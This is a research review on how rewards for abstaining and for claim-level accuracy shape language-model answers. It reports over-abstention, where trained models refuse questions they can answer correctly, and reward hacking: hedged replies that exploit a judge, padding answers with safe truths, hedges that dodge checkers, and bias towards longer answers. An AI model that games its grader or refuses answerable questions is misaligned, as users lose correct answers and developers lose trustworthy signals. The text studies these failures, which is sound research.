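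The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 points and correct answers by 6 to 10 points. Dividing the drop in correct answers by the rise in abstentions gives a rough measure of over-abstention. By this measure, a net 12 to 22 per cent of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers.

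Wei and colleagues attribute the abstentions to the model's ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge. On CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the ternary-trained Llama abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent on the full set with documents, which is decent evidence that it abstains selectively. After the same training, it abstained on only 2.7 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on them rose slightly, from 83.0 to 84.6 per cent. R-Tuning, an older method that teaches "I don't know" by imitation, left the same model abstaining on 91 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

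The result depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed matching rule, Llama declined almost every CRAG question. It got 3.6 per cent wrong and had a net score of −3.6, which means it got none right. A matching rule marks many valid answers as wrong because of their phrasing, which makes answering seem riskier than it is.

### Changing the value of an abstention

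In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions. The main set was MedMCQA, multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

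| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. Their table makes this hard to accept, because Granite lost two thirds of its correct answers at a reward of 0 and all of them at 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen's correct and wrong answers each fell by 17 percentage points, so on balance half of its new abstentions were on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The test set had only around 100 questions, which gives each figure a standard error of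 about 5 points, but this is too small to explain Granite's losses.

A simple calculation seems to explain this. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8 per cent right and 53.2 per cent wrong, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 per question. Abstention rewards of 0 and 0.3 are both higher, and Granite abstained on most or all questions in the two runs that used them. Qwen would earn +0.35 by answering everything, slightly more than the highest abstention reward, and it kept answering. Che and colleagues prove that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse can happen only if answering everything scores worse than abstaining. All eight runs here are consistent with that.

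Granite had the opposite problem on Hendrycks MATH, a set of harder problems with open-ended answers. Before training, it abstained on 0.03 per cent of them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already samples, so with an abstention reward of −0.25 the abstention rate stayed at zero, while correct answers rose from 46 to 66 per cent. Jha and colleagues then added an imitation stage before reinforcement learning, training the model to reply "I don't know" to a random 30 per cent of the training questions. With an abstention reward of −0.5, that model got 35 per cent of the problems right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 39 per cent. It was right on 57 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 66 per cent for the model that answered everything. This isn't very surprising, since the questions labelled "I don't know" were chosen at random, regardless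 of how hard the model found them.

### The abstention trap

Early in training, a model's group of sampled answers to a question often contains errors and abstentions but no correct answer. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage if it earns more than an error. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight answers per question from the same two models that Wei and colleagues used, and found that such groups dominated among those that affect abstention. In what they call the abstention trap, each update makes abstentions more common in the next groups, and the model may stop answering before it has learned which questions it could get right. With a batch size of 64, the smallest of three, ternary training quickly drove Llama to abstain on every question.

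KARL sets the reward for each question according to the model's group of eight answers. If at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar method, but they labeled the questions before training, using 256 samples for each. It did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward, which they attributed to the labels going out of date as the model changed. KARL avoids this by judging each question from the model's current answers.

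Training also runs in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group containing only errors and abstentions gets equal rewards and can't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question. All models trained on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and answered from memory. They were also tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, to see whether the behaviour carried over. Each table cell gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

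| Method | NQ, Llama | NQ, Qwen | BioASQ, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than those trained with the ternary reward in all three columns, and slightly more than the original models. They also made more errors. For Qwen on NQ, KARL's net score is only +2, compared with +7 for the ternary reward. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score, which favors answering more than the net score does. A model that always answers gets a reliability score equal to its accuracy, and one that never answers gets 0.

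The extra errors follow from the definition of "solvable". In the hard group worked out above, one answer in eight was right, so KARL would count the question as solvable and give the two abstentions an advantage of −0.38 instead of +0.71. Discouraging abstention here is meant to let training make the rare correct answer more common, but when that fails, the model has learned to guess.

In Gao and colleagues' ablation, the second stage reduced correct answers as well as errors, although they say it turns errors into abstentions without reducing accuracy. When the first stage ran for the whole of training, Llama got 50.6 per cent of NQ right and 31.4 per cent wrong. When the second stage took half the training time, these figures fell to 42.7 and 16.7 per cent. In net terms, about a third of the added abstentions replaced correct answers.

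The method also needs the right mix of questions. When Llama was trained on questions it already got right about 90 per cent of the time, it abstained on 0.5 per cent of the test questions and got 51 per cent wrong. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, much as happened with Granite on MATH.

*TIAR* (2026), another group-dependent scheme, gives an abstention a reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts at the question that succeed. The reward is +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. The break-even point is still 50 per cent, since 1 − 2p exceeds the average reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below one half. However, the gap between the two rewards is twice as large as under the ternary reward.

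### Losing answers the model still knows

Granite and the batch-64 run show that models can stop answering, but not whether they could still answer correctly. Che and colleagues tested this directly in August 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of 80 per cent hard questions, which it answered correctly 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent easy ones, which it answered correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. The model lost 4.5 points for each error. It had to begin each reply with either a token for answering or a token for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer.

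On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions anyway, it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time throughout. This is almost purely over-abstention, and it happened in all three runs. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

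The control points to shared parameters as the cause. The same parameters govern answering on all questions, so penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. The theory predicts that a model with a separate setting for each question would settle close to the correct policy.

Once the model rarely answers, the reward for easy questions does little to raise P, the probability of answering. A small change in the score behind that choice changes P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.001 when P is 0.001. The learning signal shrinks by the same factor. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Che and colleagues prove that its effect on this choice contains the same factor, so it also fades as P approaches 0 and can't be relied on to prevent a collapse. Meanwhile the average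 reward rises towards 0, from roughly −2 if the model answered everything, which looks like progress on a training chart.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, but the average probability of answering the easy questions reached only 0.65.

Their fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question, and a separate component learns to estimate whether each answer is right. In use, the system withholds answers with low estimates. With the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The 7B model answered 98 per cent of questions and reached 94 per cent accuracy, again in one run.

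Che and colleagues built their mixture so that answering every question would lose points on average. Their model also faced a forced choice at the first token, which is simpler than a chatbot's free-form refusals, and they did not test those. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of only 1, and their original models already had a net score above zero on CRAG when given documents, which probably explains why TruthRL didn't collapse. When the models had to answer from memory, the original ones scored below zero, and those trained with TruthRL abstained much more.

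### When correct answers rise too

These rewards can increase correct answers as well as abstentions. For Llama given documents, TruthRL raised the average share of correct answers from 38 to 44 per cent. The gain was largest on CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two named things, where correct answers rose from 49.5 to 68.9 per cent and abstentions only from 10.7 to 14.6 per cent. Most of the fall in errors on these questions therefore came from more correct answers, though the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 100 questions. KARL raised the share of correct answers on NQ by 3 to 4 points even when the model answered from memory.

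However, the binary reward gave more correct answers than TruthRL or KARL on every factual test set in both papers. This suggests that the gains come from practice at answering, and that rewarding abstention then reverses some of them. Training seems to increase correct answers when the right answer is already in the documents or among the model's own samples, because the model learns to produce it more reliably. When Qwen answered from memory, it had few correct samples to learn from, and its share of correct answers fell from 23 to 19 per cent under the ternary reward.

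In October 2026 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They retrained three models with TruthRL's method and tested them on three sets of factual questions. If the trained model answered 73 per cent of a set, they took the original model, used a confidence filter to drop its 27 per cent least certain answers, and compared the errors that remained. With c as the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answers is

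$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model had answered incorrectly.

TruthRL's G_ans was positive in all nine combinations of model and test set, and averaged 5 per cent. At least for these models, then, TruthRL had learned to answer better, and the claim that it only replaces errors with abstentions is false. Its G_dis averaged 84.3 per cent, which means that about 16 per cent of its abstentions were on questions the original model had answered correctly. The best filter, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, scored 84.6 per cent without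 training, so TruthRL was no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. At the same share of questions answered, the filtered models' error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is modest, but a developer can also adjust a filter at any time. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when the researchers retrained it with other abstention rewards. Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining under similar changes, so how well developers can use this reward to control abstention presumably depends on the model and the questions.

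Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also had more success with a separate selector than with changes to reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B on only 504 questions per run, and none of their changes to the training gave a consistent gain. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a trained selector answered 30.9 per cent of questions and got 14.5 per cent of those wrong. A simpler confidence filter answered 20.2 per cent and got 23.0 per cent of those wrong. On a second set, NQ-Open, the trained selector scored worse than declining every question.

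### Ambiguous replies and longer ones

A ternary reward needs a grader that can tell an abstention from an answer, because models can learn to exploit one that can't. When Gao and colleagues used a language model to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous replies. The judge could count such a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as uncertain if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for a wrong answer either way. In theory, a hedged guess like this scores better than either answering or abstaining. Gao and colleagues don't say how common these replies were. They stopped them by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sending only the remaining replies to the judge, so a guess that includes one of these phrases can no longer count as correct.

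This removes the reward for answering and abstaining in the same reply, but not the extra words. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what happens after farmers drive away the hawks that eat their chickens. The original model picked a wrong option in one short sentence. The ternary-trained model predicted more chickens, then added "but I don't know the exact outcome", which counted as an abstention. The KARL-trained model gave a reason, used "likely" twice and chose the right option. In their other example, the original model replied in two words, while both trained models again wrote full sentences.

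Two chosen examples can't establish a trend. These models also had no separate space for reasoning, so a sentence of reasoning inside the reply may be there because it helps them get the answer right. Average reply lengths before and after training would help settle the question, but Gao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues don't report them. They give only the maximum lengths allowed in training, which were 64 tokens for KARL's factual answers, 2,048 for TruthRL and 1,024 for the abstention-reward study. In the collapse experiments, a refusal ended the reply, so the model couldn't learn to add caveats around it.

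*Abstain-R1* (2026) tracks reply length while training a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and then give a correct clarification, which is also rewarded. The average reply grew slightly at first and then shrank steadily, while accuracy on answerable questions ended above the original model's. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rewarding abstention makes models wordy, because the average covers all replies. It could fall if short refusals replaced long failed attempts, even if the remaining answers had grown.

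## Rewards for long answers: false claims, safe claims and padding

A short factual answer is right, wrong or an abstention. A biography of several paragraphs might contain thirty claims, twenty of them correct and ten made up. A single grade for the whole text wouldn't show which claims are false, so testers usually check long answers claim by claim.

### From a text to a percentage

FActScore, from 2023, introduced an approach that later methods follow. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, a search finds passages in a source such as Wikipedia, and a language model checks whether they support it. Claim precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the search may have missed the right page.

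FActScore assumes that every claim can be proved or disproved, which works for biographies but not for answers that mix facts with advice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore changed the splitting step to extract only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. No outside source could confirm "I want to be upfront about my limits", so a checker that follows this definition ignores it, and such statements don't affect claim precision, however many an answer contains.

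### Ten claims, seven of them true

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and seven are true. The table shows how different changes to the answer affect its claim precision.

| Change | Claims counted | True | Claim precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 70% | Unchanged |
| Delete the three false claims | 7 | 7 | 100% | Shorter |
| Hedge them; the checker skips hedged claims | 7 | 7 | 100% | Longer |
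| Hedge them; the checker counts hedged claims | 10 | 7 | 70% | Longer |
| Add ten safe truths | 20 | 17 | 85% | About double |

Padding an answer achieves half the improvement of deleting its false claims, and it leaves all of those claims in place. It is also easier to learn, because the model only has to add facts it can state reliably, without identifying which of its claims are false.

Those facts needn't be interesting. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could have perfect precision if it just repeated "Biden is a human" ten times. To prevent this, it counts only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another.

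Adding a claim to an answer raises its expected claim precision only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the precision of the answer so far. A claim that is 75 per cent likely to be true therefore raises the expected precision of an answer at 70 per cent but lowers it for an answer at 95 per cent. A model trained on precision alone should drop its doubtful claims, and it can raise its score further by adding safe ones. Whether the answer ends up shorter or longer depends on how many safe claims the model adds.

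### No credit if anything is wrong

One way to stop rewarding padding is to give no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and web pages on the subject, and 0 if it finds any. In the example, the original answer and the padded one both score 0, while the one with the false claims deleted scores 1.

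Extra claims can only lower the chance that an answer contains no false ones. If each claim is 95 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 60 per cent chance of being entirely true. That chance falls to 36 per cent with twenty claims and 21 per cent with thirty.

The researchers trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on factual requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected up to ten web pages for each request in advance. During training, a search picked out the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole answer in one pass. The researchers instructed it not to count omissions as errors, and to accept information missing from the passages if nothing contradicted it. An invented detail can therefore earn full credit if it is too obscure to appear in the passages.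 The tests on long answers were stricter, and counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

The comparison included several other methods. In one, the model was trained to imitate the most accurate of its own eight answers. In another, direct preference optimization (DPO), it was trained on pairs of answers to favor the more accurate one. Two runs used reinforcement learning, one with a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with VeriScore. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims that are unsupported on the long-answer sets, Biography and WildHallucination, and the percentage of answers that are wrong on the short-answer sets, PopQA and GPQA. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge picks the model's answer over a reference model's, adjusted for length.

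| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

On WildHallucination, the all-or-nothing reward did barely better than VeriScore. It had a clearer advantage on short answers and on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore model tended to write general, superficial text, and they blame partial credit for encouraging irrelevant or trivially true statements. To limit the damage, they stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the all-or-nothing reward.

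Qwen3-8B learned to abstain although nobody had added examples of abstention. After training, it declined 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA questions. Based on the reported rates, its share of correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 per cent on PopQA and from about 49 to 44 per cent on GPQA. On net, about one in twenty of the new abstentions on PopQA replaced a correct answer, as did about one in six on GPQA. When told to give its best guess, the trained model was as accurate as the original, which suggests that it had kept its knowledge.

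An abstention earns 1, the same as a correct answer, while a guess with probability p of being right earns only p on average. The reward alone never favours answering unless the model is certain, so it is somewhat surprising that the model kept answering at all. The KL penalty for drifting from the original model keeps it from always abstaining, but Che and colleagues showed that this penalty can weaken once a model rarely answers. In one comparison, a KL weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The right weight seems to depend on the model, because the main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001 and kept most of its correct detail.

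In that run, the average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the judge rated them about as highly as before. This is fairly direct evidence that punishing false statements need not make a model wordy. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues also report that their models acknowledged uncertainty about particular facts in long answers. They did not count hedges or remarks about honesty, so these could still take up a larger share of a shorter answer.

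### Removing doubtful claims or flagging them

A model can also learn by imitation how to handle doubtful claims. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) starts with good answers written by people. Such answers often contain facts that a particular model barely knows, and imitating them may teach the model to state obscure details whether or not it knows them.

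The researchers identified doubtful claims by looking at the alternatives to which the model gave high probability at each token. A claim counts as more uncertain if the model assigns more probability to wordings that would contradict it. They labelled the most uncertain quarter of claims as doubtful, then made two versions of the training answers. In the "cut" version, another language model rewrote each answer without its doubtful claims. The "flag" version kept the answer unchanged and added a closing section that listed them.

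With Llama-3.1-8B and the full main training set, 50.2 per cent of claims in biographies were supported after ordinary training, 70.5 per cent after cutting and 49.8 per cent after flagging. A judge told to ignore correctness scored the answers for informativeness, giving 15.6 after ordinary training, 10.0 after cutting and 15.8 after flagging.

Cutting doubtful claims from the training answers raised the share of supported claims in every comparison, across two models, two test sets and eight mixtures of training data. Llama's answers became less informative in all 16 of its comparisons, but those of the larger Qwen2.5-14B became more informative in 11 of 16. So cutting these claims doesn't necessarily make a capable model less useful.

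Flagging could not have improved truthfulness much as Wu and colleagues measured it, because they removed the closing section before scoring, so a false claim that the model had flagged still counted as false. It is fairer to judge the flags by whether they would help a reader find the errors, and they barely did. Wu and colleagues average the share of false claims that the model flagged with the share of true claims that it left unflagged, so random flags would score 50 per cent. Their models scored between about 50 and 55 per cent, which means the models flagged false claims at most 11 percentage points more often than true ones.

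If a model flagged a quarter of the claims in the same ten-claim answer, with a gap of 8 points, it would flag two or three, and on average fewer than one of those would be false. A reader who checked the flagged claims would spend more time on true claims than on false ones and still miss about two of the three errors.

Better training on the same signal would bring only limited improvement. Even with the best possible cutoff for the uncertainty measure, the score rarely exceeded 65 per cent. The models had learned to predict their own uncertainty moderately well, but uncertainty does not reliably predict error.

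Flagging also adds text. The closing section repeats up to ten flagged claims. If there are more, it says that the model is unconfident about most of the answer, and if there are none, it says that the model is confident in everything above. Every training example therefore ends with the model describing its own confidence. The instructions at the start of each example asked for this section, so a model trained this way might omit it in ordinary use. Still, the training could plausibly lead a model to talk about its honesty without any reward for doing so.

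### Paying for detail and relevance

Developers who want long answers can reward detail as well as precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, used the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and the bracket is 1 if a language model prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights for detail and relevance. To make this practical for reinforcement learning, they cut the time VeriScore needs for one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

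The relevance term came from an early run in which someone asked the model who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. This padding is informative, unlike "Biden is a human", so a rule against trivial or repeated claims wouldn't catch it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights. The next table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

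| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision also had the worst win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers added general facts with little bearing on the question. The reward for their chosen model gives no weight to detail. That model made about 40 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the original model, but more of them were true. When the weight on detail, λ, was set to 0.1, the number of claims per answer rose to 61.

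The ten-claim example shows why the weight λ matters. If the logarithm is natural and we ignore relevance, deleting the three false claims earns 0.90 at λ = 0.01, and adding ten safe ones earns 0.84. At λ = 0.1, deletion earns 1.08 and padding earns 1.10, so the model gets a higher reward for keeping its errors and adding safe claims. Deleting the errors and then padding would earn even more, but the model would have to be able to find the errors.

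In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers from the base model, check the claims and list the true ones. The reward for a new answer depends on its coverage, meaning how many of the listed facts it includes and gets right, and on a truthfulness score for its claims. Irrelevant truths that aren't on the list don't increase coverage, and a separate term penalises excessive length. Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrificed coverage for precision.

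Testers also combine the two in a single score, F1. Let S be the number of supported claims, A the number of all claims and K the number of correct claims expected in a good answer. While S is below K,

$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{A+K}$$

Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. The original ten-claim answer scores 0.70 if K is 10, so adding any claim more than 35 per cent likely to be true would raise its expected score. Training a model on this score would encourage guessing, though less than an accuracy test does.

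*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retested the all-or-nothing reward on five sets of questions, using F1 as the measure. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.1, but Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.8, and Qwen3-4B fell from 60.6 to 59.7. Teaching models to decline whole questions did much worse, with average scores between 24 and 44. The Qwen3 results are hard to reconcile with the earlier result on biographies. If a model makes far fewer unsupported claims and keeps its correct ones, F1 should rise clearly, but Qwen3-8B's biography score stayed at about 40. The two teams used different training questions and checkers, and Luo and colleagues may not have tuned a rival method as carefully as their own. Until someone resolves the difference, the claim that this reward removes errors with almost no loss of correct detail rests on one team's runs.

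A detail reward can also make answers much longer without making them truer. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The usual reward is coverage, the weighted share of rubric items that the answer satisfies. Their reward, FORK, combines coverage with a stricter precision that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. To measure necessity, FORK gives each rubric item one unit of credit and splits it equally among the sentences that address the item, so repetition lowers the credit per sentence and irrelevant sentences get none.

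| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two added criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The lengths are presumably in characters, since training used a limit of 2,000 tokens. The coverage-trained model was probably reaching that limit. In one example, it answered a question about an allergic cough, ended with "Stay well!", and then restarted the answer several times.

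The two added criteria rewarded answers without padding and without factual errors. They made little difference, probably because they were two lines in a long list that mostly rewarded more content. FORK's precision applies to every sentence, so it is harder to outweigh. In the example, if the ten original claims all address the rubric and the ten safe truths don't, padding lowers this precision from 70 to 35 per cent. Even so, FORK's answers were 45 per cent longer than the original model's.

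### Whether a hedge counts as a claim

As with short answers, whether hedging raises the reward depends on the checker. Chen, Asai and colleagues published instructions telling their claim extractor how to handle phrases such as "may be" and "could be". It should extract the underlying factual claim if documents or reputable reports would support it, and leave out pure speculation that no document reports. Followed literally, these instructions would count hedged claims that are true but not those that are invented, so hedging the three false claims would raise precision from 70 to 100 per cent. In practice, the extractor receives only the question and the answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

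The number of claims in their biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but some of the missing claims may still be in the text, with hedges that made the extractor skip them. The shorter answers on AlpacaEval suggest that the model mostly deleted claims, though a count of hedges before and after training would be better evidence.

The instructions for the all-or-nothing reward don't cover hedges. If an answer says "perhaps 1923" and the date on the web page is 1911, the checker might let it pass, and a model could then hedge every doubtful detail and still get full credit. The checker might instead count the hedge as a contradiction, so that hedging earns nothing even where the doubt would be useful to a reader. Neither rule rewards calibration, which would require giving more credit for hedging a doubtful claim than for hedging a certain one.

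*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalises hedges directly. Each answer can contain a number of uncertain phrases without penalty, depending on its length. Every phrase beyond that number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five too many reduce it to about 61 per cent of its original value. The aim is to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically, while still allowing an occasional "possibly". The penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, and a model may be able to hedge more without penalty by writing a longer description.

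## Why graders and training rules favour longer and surer answers

A model may learn to surround its answers with caveats from a reward for honesty. But rewards for general quality and the arithmetic of the training algorithm can also lengthen answers, even when developers aren't trying to reduce hallucinations. Researchers need to rule out both causes before they attribute wordy answers to anti-hallucination training.

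### How a preference for length gets into a grader

Suppose the people whose choices train a reward model pick the longer of two equally good replies 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. To match those choices, the reward model has to score the longer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training can amplify a small gap like this. Suppose a GRPO group contains four long replies and four short ones that are otherwise equal. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the long replies get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, and they would even if the gap were only 0.004. Real replies differ in other ways too, so a slight preference for length takes more samples to have an effect. But it favours longer replies on every question, while most of the other differences average out.

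In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for why such preferences last. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, which often ends up reflecting whatever is easy to detect, such as length, formatting or an authoritative tone. These are also easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. If another language model does the grading, its preferences replace those of the human raters. The explanation is a hypothesis for organising a large literature, and the survey doesn't test it with an experiment of its own.

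### What graders do with length now

By 2024, Singhal and colleagues had studied length correlations in training from human preferences, and Dubois and colleagues had adjusted the AlpacaEval test to control for length. Since then, some developers have curated their training data to remove the preference for longer replies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares an open reward model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, with four newer ones that score near the top of public rankings.

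They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem they took a right answer and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had a small Llama model expand the right answers to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each grader scored the right answer above the wrong one.

| Grader | Right answer at normal length | Right answer, lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
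| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa grader did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 84 per cent comes almost entirely from preferring the longer text. It would presumably favour a long wrong answer over a short right one about as often. The four newer graders show the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues call overcorrection. Lengthening a right answer lowered its score by between 8 and 25 percentage points. Some of that drop may be justified, since a small model that pads out a solution can make it clumsier or introduce mistakes.

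The results are different outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a collection of replies to varied requests, scores still rose with length for all five graders. The rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer graders. These figures pool replies to different requests, and the better replies may simply be longer. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 replies to the same request, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 across the five graders.

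The evidence for a strong bias towards longer answers comes mostly from an older grader. Newer open graders have a weaker bias, which can be towards longer or shorter answers, and companies don't publish the graders they use to train their own chatbots. A grader can also make answers longer without favouring length itself, as Ryu and colleagues' coverage reward did.

### Dividing the penalty by the length of the answer

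Even a grader with no bias can produce longer answers if the training rule spreads its verdict unevenly. In the original version of GRPO, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each response, so a response with advantage A and length L gives each of its tokens a weight of

$$\frac{A}{L}$$

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long and 0.0025 if it is 400.

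Suppose two wrong answers are identical for the first 100 tokens, then one stops and the other goes on to 400. Each receives a total penalty of 1, spread evenly over its tokens, so training lowers the probability of stopping with a weight of 0.01 but lowers the probability of continuing with a weight of only 0.0025. After the update, a model that has written those 100 tokens is more likely to continue.

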